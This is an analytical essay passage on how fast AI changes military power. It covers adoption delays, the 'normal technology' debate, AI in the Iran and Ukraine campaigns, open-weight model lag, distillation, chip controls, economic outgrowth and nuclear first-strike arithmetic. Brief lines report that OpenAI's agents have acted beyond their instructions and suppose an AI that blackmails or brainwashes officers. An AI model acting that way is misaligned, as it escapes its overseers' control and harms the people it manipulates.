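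Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, that the delay may be getting shorter with each technology. The table supports this only if computers are counted from the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip and made desktop machines cheap. Counted from the first electronic computers, the delay was no shorter than for electricity. Three technologies are also too few to establish a trend, and economists still disagree about electricity's effect on productivity. In a 2014 study of five industrial countries, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou doubted that electrification had raised productivity as much as the theory requires.

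The same problem affects forecasts for AI. Ding and Dafoe start their count in the early 2010s, when deep learning, the method behind today's models, began to outperform older ones. They add about forty years and arrive at around the 2050s. Adding the microprocessor's 25 years instead would give the late 2030s. If the count starts with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers founded the field, AI has already taken seventy years.

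The 2050s forecast is for when AI will have spread across most military uses. Single uses of electricity, such as naval wireless, arrived much sooner than that stage, so the forecast doesn't rule out AI deciding a battle in the 2020s.

### What takes the time

General-purpose technologies are slow to change military power partly because they need other inventions before they are much use. Bell Labs developed the transistor largely to improve telephone networks, but those networks took much longer to adopt it than hearing aids and computers, which used it within a decade. One company can redesign a small product like a hearing aid, but engineers have to keep a telephone network working with millions of old parts while they replace them.

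Warships had a similar problem. In the 1880s a first-class British ship carried three dynamos, each supplying 16 kilowatts (200 amps at 80 volts). After the Second World War a single generator could supply 1,000 kilowatts. Each new use of electricity needed more power and more cable, which left less space for everything else on board. By 1960 electrical equipment made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

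Training took even longer. Fiske, the American naval inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States did not form one until war with Spain broke out eight years later. The corps had about a thousand engineers. In 1899 Congress merged the navy's engineers with its other officers, on the principle that every naval officer should be something of an engineer. Britain did not create a separate corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942.

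The need to reorganise is the hardest cause of delay to remove because reorganisation threatens people who have the power to refuse it. The American captains who resisted radio did so because they understood it, and fifteen years of technical progress did not change their minds. According to the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to make the navy rely on radio.

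War speeds up all three processes. Britain's new maintenance corps had 158,000 officers and men by May 1945, less than three years after its creation. Peacetime delays are therefore a poor guide to how fast a military will adopt a technology once it fears defeat, although training engineers still takes time.

Governments can also shorten the delay in peacetime by building what a technology needs. *Beyond the Frontier* (Curtis, 2026) describes American rural electrification, dams and highways as public works that carried new industries across the continent. For AI, the equivalents are power stations, transmission lines and data centres, which Curtis expects to take decades. Decades seems too long for data centres, since companies have built very large ones in a year or two, but power lines and new working habits may well take that long.

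### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. It uses "normal" to mean that AI will change society through the same slow stages as electricity and the internet, and that people can remain in control of it. A technology can be normal in this sense and still be important, as those two are.

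The spread of a general technology can be divided into four stages that are often treated as one. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns a method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use the product. *Diffusion* is the wider process in which firms, professions and laws adapt to it. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden improvement in invention may take years to affect diffusion.

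Each stage also needs its own kind of evidence. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches the first stage with test scores, the second with experiments on how much a product helps its users, and the later ones with surveys and economic statistics. A record score on a programming test is therefore weak evidence that an army's supply office works better.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to gain the next 100 million. Many American doctors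 say they use AI, but the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

These examples are fair but old, and the first partly reflects a model menu that few users understood. Use of the reasoning models rose sharply after OpenAI made the choice of model automatic. That delay came from product design, which a company can fix in weeks. Delays caused by law or rival institutions last longer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of not modernising.

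They have since changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In 2025 they wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 this exception was more prominent. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

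In November they and a colleague founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes plans for regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote. The three researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks with answers that a program can check, where they accept that progress has been rapid.

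Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, and that prediction has come close to failing. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but another year of progress at that pace would contradict it.

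A large effect on the economy or on war within a few years would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis. Better models alone cannot refute it, because the thesis allows for rapid improvement in models.

### How much people use AI at work

Surveys from 2026 show that many Americans have used AI at work but few rely on it. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. A quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, unchanged from before.

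These surveys cover different groups, so subtracting one figure from another would be misleading. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm as one business, while Gallup's percentages refer to people, many of whom work for large employers. In November, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that the use of AI was "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026), which is consistent with all three surveys. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes a similar conclusion from a long-running Stanford study, that AI "is not yet paying its way".

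The number of hours people spend using AI may matter more than the number of people who have tried it. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor used these figures to argue that AI was not spreading unusually fast. The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison, and the figures predate agents that work for hours on their own. An agent can do a day's work after a five-minute instruction, so measuring the user's time now understates the agent's contribution.

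Profits are also an imperfect measure, because competition can cancel out the gains. Two law firms that both draft faster may send each other longer documents. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such arms races in legal services and scientific research, where more output does not necessarily leave anyone better off. The problem is worse for armies. If both sides choose targets twice as fast, neither may gain, but either would be in serious trouble if it alone lacked the technology.

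### AI in recent military operations

Armed forces have moved quickly to give their people access to AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots, to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 1.1 million unique users. More than a third of those eligible had tried the site within about two months, far faster than any navy adopted radio. But that count includes people who logged in only once as well as officers who use a chatbot every day to plan exercises.

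Several people Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would matter more than the technology. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the military to a dinner guest with a wired jaw, who cannot eat however good the food is. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another thought officials already knew enough about AI but had not used it enough to believe what they knew.

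Project Maven, which Shanahan had led, is the closest modern equivalent to the navy's adoption of radio. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In February 2024 an American official said that such software had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By then Maven had grown into a system that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps officers match targets to weapons. Reuters reported in March 2026, nine years after the project began, that the Pentagon would make it a permanent programme with stable funding. The comparable period for radio was about fifteen years.

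In 2026 American forces also used general language models in combat operations. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though nobody explained publicly what it did. On 28 February the United States began an air campaign against Iran and struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested and ranked targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his staff were using AI to sift large amounts of data and said people made the final decisions.

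The number of targets struck does not measure how much the AI contributed. Planners had studied Iran for decades, and a thousand strikes in a day also need aircraft, missiles and fuel. Listing targets faster helps only if they are the right targets, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the strikes weakened Iran's forces or how many of the targets older methods would have found.

An earlier exercise allows a better comparison. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the corps faced no enemy jamming its communications or faking targets. Computers and sensors had also improved since 2003 for reasons unrelated to AI, so the comparison suggests a large saving in staff but does not show how much of it came from AI.

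The strongest evidence of an effect on fighting comes from small drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by video until it hits, but jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. With newer drones, the pilot can mark a target, and software then recognises it in the camera image and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An attacker would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

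Bondar's figures come largely from people who build and fly the drones, and success varies with weather and jamming. Still, a gain this large would be hard to explain by their optimism alone. The guidance had not yet changed the war as a whole, because only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had it.

This software is much narrower than a language model and requires little reorganisation. A cheap extra computer goes into an existing drone, and the pilot's unit, orders and supply line stay the same. Armies adopted searchlights quickly in the 1870s for much the same reason. The evidence from Ukraine therefore suggests that individual uses of AI can bring fast gains, but it does not show how long the slower work of reorganising a headquarters around machines that do most of its staff work will take.

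### Whether agents can do the integration themselves

Unlike earlier technologies, AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it. An AI agent can rewrite old software so that two databases work together, draft new procedures and teach staff to use them. A shortage of skilled people to redesign factories around electric motors slowed the adoption of electricity. If agents can do most of the work of adopting AI, such a shortage may slow AI much less.

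The blogger theahura (2026) takes this furthest in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the only real disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. When a model fails at a job, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. Adoption can be fast in favourable conditions. The agents used by OpenAI's research staff already work about three days for every day a human works. But a company that makes AI has unusually skilled users, computerised work, and managers who want the change.

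As AI models improve, the difficulties for most organisations move to data, identity, workflows and testing, according to TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026). Identity means deciding which people and programs may see or change which records. An AI agent that plans military deliveries may need supply records from one service and secret intelligence from another. The agent can write the connecting software in an afternoon, but an official in each service still has to approve the connection, and each will take the blame if secrets leak.

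The bottleneck calculation for research also applies to adoption. Suppose a new planning system takes ten years to introduce, with six years of technical work and four of approvals, trials and retraining. If agents do the technical work ten times faster, that work takes 0.6 years and the whole project takes 4.6 years instead of ten. Even faster agents could not bring the total below four years unless the military changed how it approves and tests equipment.

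Better agents might shorten the trials too, by running simulations or finding faults earlier. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They conclude that reform should start with the bottleneck, not that AI won't matter. A defence ministry could likewise test software continuously instead of once before purchase. But someone with authority would have to order that change and accept more mistakes.

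Of the delays in adopting a technology, AI agents are least able to remove those caused by disputes over authority. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that even AGI would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people. When the American navy adopted radio, more electricians would not have persuaded a captain to take orders from an office on land. An agent that reassigns a general's staff, or recommends targets directly to a junior officer, raises the same question of who is in command.

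Commanders also have better reason to be cautious about AI agents than the captains had about radio, because OpenAI's agents have acted beyond their instructions, which a radio never did. An army at peace can limit what agents can access, which prolongs the delay, but an army that is losing a war may give them wide access and accept the risk. The first military to reorganise around general AI may therefore not be the one with the best models.

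## Whether the leader can keep its advantage

Rivals can copy a new technology during the years a military spends reorganising around it. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, whose view Ding and Dafoe tested on electricity, expect them to do so. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) classifies technologies by who develops them and how much they cost to start developing. Governments pay for what he calls prestige technology, such as nuclear weapons, which few can afford. Private firms develop general-purpose technology at lower cost and sell it widely, so laggards soon have it too. He therefore expects a levelling effect, in which military gaps narrow as a commercially driven technology spreads quickly.

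*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the railway as an example of a military advantage that did not last. Railways let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than ever before, but merchants wanted fast freight just as much. Companies therefore built dense networks in many countries, and no army could keep a lead for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian customers and cost a great deal, so hardly anyone has copied them.

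Horowitz doesn't expect the leader's advantage to erode in every case. Software spreads easily once someone has written it, but training an advanced AI takes a lot of hardware, and if that stays expensive, the leader keeps its edge for longer. Some military AI may also have no civilian counterpart. A program that coordinates a whole battle has to keep working while an enemy jams its sensors and feeds it false data, which few commercial programs are built to withstand. Militaries are also slow to adopt anything that threatens the standing of their senior officers. The British invented the aircraft carrier but mostly wanted its planes to spot targets for battleships, while the Americans and Japanese used it as a moving airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

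Ding and Dafoe argue that buying one dynamo was not enough to electrify an army. Under their industrial dependency hypothesis, a general-purpose technology can reinforce a strong military's position, as electricity did for Britain against Russia.

The two sides partly measure different things. Horowitz focuses mostly on when rivals can get a technology, while Ding and Dafoe focus mostly on how thoroughly rivals use it. One of Horowitz's own examples supports Ding and Dafoe's reply. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them. The reply is strongest for countries with little computing industry of their own, and it doesn't settle the contest between the United States and China, which both have large AI industries.

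Rivalry may speed up copying, so a lead that frightens other governments may not last as long. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among them.

### How long earlier leads lasted

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
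| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Stealth fighter's engine in a production aircraft | United States, 2005 | China, apparently 2026 | About 20 years |
| PD-1 cancer drug, national approval | United States, 2014 | China, 2018 | 4 years |
| Messenger RNA vaccine, national approval | United States, 2020 | China, 2023 | Just over 2 years |

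The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union the design. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. But the United States kept the larger arsenal for about thirty years. It had roughly 170 warheads at the time of the first Soviet test, and the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one only in the late 1970s.

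How long a country's technological lead lasts is a poor guide to what its government can do with that lead. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this gave it limited influence. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

Jet engines are hard to copy because making them depends so much on their makers' practical skill. Methods in biotechnology spread almost at once because biologists publish them. American and European scientists described how to cut DNA with CRISPR in 2012, and in 2016 Chinese doctors were the first to treat a patient using cells edited with CRISPR. Finished products take longer, as the cancer drugs and vaccines in the table show, but their gap of two to four years is far closer to the atomic bomb's than to the jet engine's. Although two years would be a very long time to wait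 for a vaccine, so short a gap counts against the fear that a country that loses its lead in biotechnology can never recover it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For AI, the clearest record of copying comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

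Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the lag built up afterwards. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure for any single date depends on when models are released.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, made its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

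| Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Overall ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |

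The overall lag has therefore been fairly steady for a year, while the lag in cybersecurity is about twice as long. AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out.

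Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier can differ widely, even for the same pair of models. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier, which matches the gap since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. But in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, open models match GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter lags probably understate the gap somewhat.

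All these figures also leave out unreleased models. If a company tests a model for six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, the company's lead is nine months.

A model that trails those of Anthropic or OpenAI can still do harm, because an attacker only needs to be ahead of the victim's defences. When the makers of the Firefox browser write a security fix, the code becomes public before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

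### How rivals copy a model

A leader's knowledge reaches rivals most easily through publication. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. Companies publish less now, but even an announcement can help a rival. In September 2024, OpenAI released a graph showing that its o1 model improved steadily when it had longer to reason. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, points out that this disclosure alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later.

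Rivals can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the imitator learns more from each. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the companies used networks of resellers to get round geographic bans, and that distillation was the core of their strategy and cut the time and cost of building a leading model.

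Moonshot attributes its progress mainly to its own designs. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, though it may have collected answers earlier or got past the new defences. Its own designs and distillation could both have contributed, since a company needs good engineers to make use of copied answers. A company also cannot distil a model that its owner keeps private.

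Unpublished knowledge spreads when people change jobs. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer at Google had all left the company by 2023, several of them to start competitors. Knowledge can also be stolen, by insiders as well as hackers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms.

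A model's stolen parameters are the finished product, unlike the drawings of an engine, and anyone with suitable chips can run them the same day. But the thief doesn't get the team that will build the next model, and at the present pace of progress a stolen model is out of date within months.

### Why computing capacity is harder to copy

AI chips are much harder to obtain than a model file. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares computing power to oil because both are scarce, concentrated in a few places and possible to cut off. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The estimate is based on known machines, which are a minority of the total, and the United States and China have both added a lot of capacity since.

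If those shares are roughly right, and both countries had the same model, the United States could run five copies for every one China ran. In 2018, Horowitz could reasonably assume that a trained algorithm needed little computing power to run. That no longer holds for models that reason at length or work in teams of hundreds, so a country that steals a model gains less from it than the original owner does if it has less computing power.

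The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market. It designs the chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with about 90 percent of all leading-edge processors. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government that controls one stage of the supply chain can slow everyone at later stages.

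Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese manufacturers have had to use older chip-printing machines, which need more steps and spoil more chips. Some restricted chips still reach China through smugglers, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. The controls also change with politics. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip that the controls had blocked, to approved Chinese customers.

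John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that the controls would backfire, because Chinese companies were learning to use scarce chips efficiently. In late 2024 DeepSeek had matched the performance of GPT-4, a 2023 model, for about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips instead of competing for them. A company with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods and train a larger model.

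IAPS is right that more computing is better, but America's large lead in chips has not produced a large lead in the quality of the best public models. China has perhaps a fifth of American computing capacity, yet the Chinese company Moonshot has come within about three months of the frontier. The chip gap probably matters more for how many people, companies and military units can use those models at once. Pruet and colleagues still list as an open question whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power. American computing is also vulnerable because most of its chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

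### What a three-month lead is worth

If progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. METR calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. If AI as a whole had sped up by the same factor, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as 21 months did at the old pace.

Copying may not speed up as much as the leader's progress. According to a reply to Davidson on the forum LessWrong, leaks and spying happen at human speed. If a spy needs a year to get a job in a laboratory and bring something out, the follower falls behind by seven times as much progress as before. Distillation is an exception because AI agents can speed it up by writing the questions, sorting the answers and training the new model. The steady overall lag of three to four months is consistent with this, since followers could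 not have stayed so close to an accelerating leader without accelerating too.

21 months probably overstates the military value of the lead. The factor of seven applies only to predicting text. METR estimated the pace of improvement at Anthropic at about double, which would make a three-month lead worth only six months. And if two armies each need four years to approve and introduce a planning system, a three-month head start will make little difference.

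A military whose AI model is only three months ahead of its rival's will not get faster missiles or more ships in that time. The lead is worth most where software can act immediately. Three months could be enough for the military to find and exploit flaws in the rival's networks, or to fix flaws in its own networks before the rival's model can find them.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

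Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how an economic lead might grow by itself until it became a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Today an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, it could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output still. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with:

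**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

Here *Y₀* is an economy's output at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. The economy's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so an economy that is 50% larger has a 50% higher growth rate.

Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. One country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world, with 40 percent, starts at 2 percent. The leader's share rises to 63 percent after ten years, 69 after twenty, 86 after thirty and 98 after thirty-three. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60 percent. The formula gives the leader infinite output a few months after year thirty-three, so it must fail before then, and the argument works only if the formula holds long enough for the leader to pull far ahead. Davidson acknowledges that most economists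 do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output. Otherwise the others can trade with one another, form a larger economy and outgrow the leader. The United States has about 25 percent. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since multiplying the share would give 200 percent. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of world output. But by the usual estimates Britain never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, and it is far easier to multiply a tiny share than a large one. A bloc is a more plausible leader, because the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

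No country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson answers that if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and with very fast growth it would soon recover. This assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output, which might not be true if the leader has the software and other countries have the factories.

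Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would compete fiercely for such contracts. The new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

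A simple calculation shows how fast growth would have to be for a short delay to matter. If a follower of the same size takes the same path as the leader but later, its output relative to the leader's is:

**Follower / leader = 2^(−delay / doubling time)**

If output doubled every year, roughly the rate Davidson expected for machines and factories soon after AGI, a follower three months behind would have 84 percent of the leader's output. If output doubled every month, the follower would have an eighth. Davidson now finds faster doubling more plausible than he first did. The follower may also be further behind in factories than in models. If it were two years behind and output doubled every year, it would have a quarter of the leader's output.

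During the Industrial Revolution, Britain outgrew countries that could not adopt the new machines, but countries that could adopt them caught up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The United States and Germany caught up with Britain in roughly a century. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. That seems much more likely between rich and poor countries than between the United States and China.

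Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls against authoritarian states. Members of the bloc might hesitate because they could be left behind next. Once 51 people out of 100 have left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. American policy also partly works against the effort to stop copying, since the White House paper lists technology exports as a means to AI dominance, and exports help foreigners learn.

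Davidson suggests that a country that got far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where all but about a billionth of the sun's energy goes. He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop it. A nuclear-armed state whose share of world output was shrinking towards zero would have reason to use force while it still could.

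## Whether general intelligence could bring decisive military superiority

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. North Korea has about 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but no American president can safely invade it. To impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival, a country with superior AI would first have to take away the rival's second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways of doing this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The country could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the launch order. Or it could build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back.

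Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could bring decisive military superiority. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, and thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

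His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The war is good evidence that better technology can crush a large conventional army in open desert. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition might never have attacked if it had.

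RAND's "splendid first cyber strike", the wonder weapon in Mitre's testimony, would only prevent the enemy from retaliating with a cyberattack. The enemy could still launch missiles unless the strike also disabled its launch systems.

### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, answers claims like Aschenbrenner's in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He allows that superintelligence may be possible and asks what a nuclear-armed state without it could still do.

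He first argues that nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike. Thousands of uncertain steps, involving sensors, missiles and people, have to go right the first time. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by studying millions of flights, but no such records exist for nuclear attacks. An AI could run simulations, but these depend on assumptions about the enemy. A president would have no good way to check an AI's estimate that a strike had a 99 percent chance of success.

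The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder, cheaply and without advanced AI. Fearon suggests decoys and random choices, since even a superintelligence cannot predict a coin toss that a general makes in a closed room. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges and in tunnels. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that crews can string netting over roads, build dummy trucks and move at night or under cloud cover. A navy can play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers elsewhere.

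To protect launch systems from hacking, a state can disconnect them from outside networks and authenticate radio orders with random codes printed on paper. Disconnection isn't perfect. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a memory stick. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he thinks such an AI would cause worse problems than this one.

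Finally, a state could deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could hide small bombs in an enemy's country in advance, as smugglers hide drugs, and he notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Nuclear bombs are riskier to smuggle, since they give off radiation and their owner could lose control of them. But a government that expected to lose its missiles might accept those risks.

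### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads, about as many as China has. A strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 30. If missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, three get through on average, and the chance that none gets through is about 4 percent.

Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying almost every weapon. If an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each of *n* targets, and success against one has no bearing on the others, then:

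**Chance of destroying every target = pⁿ**

| Chance against each target | 30 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 21 percent | 0.6 percent | Almost zero |
| 99 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 97 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent |

A target here is anything that carries weapons, so a submarine counts as one target even though it may carry as many as 200 warheads. The arithmetic favours a defender with many separate launchers. It helps Britain much less, because Britain relies on submarines alone and normally has one on patrol. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying any single target would have the same chance of destroying everything Britain has on patrol.

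The formula fails if one action can disable many weapons at once. Suppose an attack on the rival's command systems has an 80 percent chance of blocking every launch order. The attacker then has an 80 percent chance of escaping retaliation, whether the rival has 100 launchers or 300. But if the attack failed, the attacker would face the whole arsenal. Shared faults can also hurt the attacker, because a decoy that fools one copy of an AI model may fool every copy.

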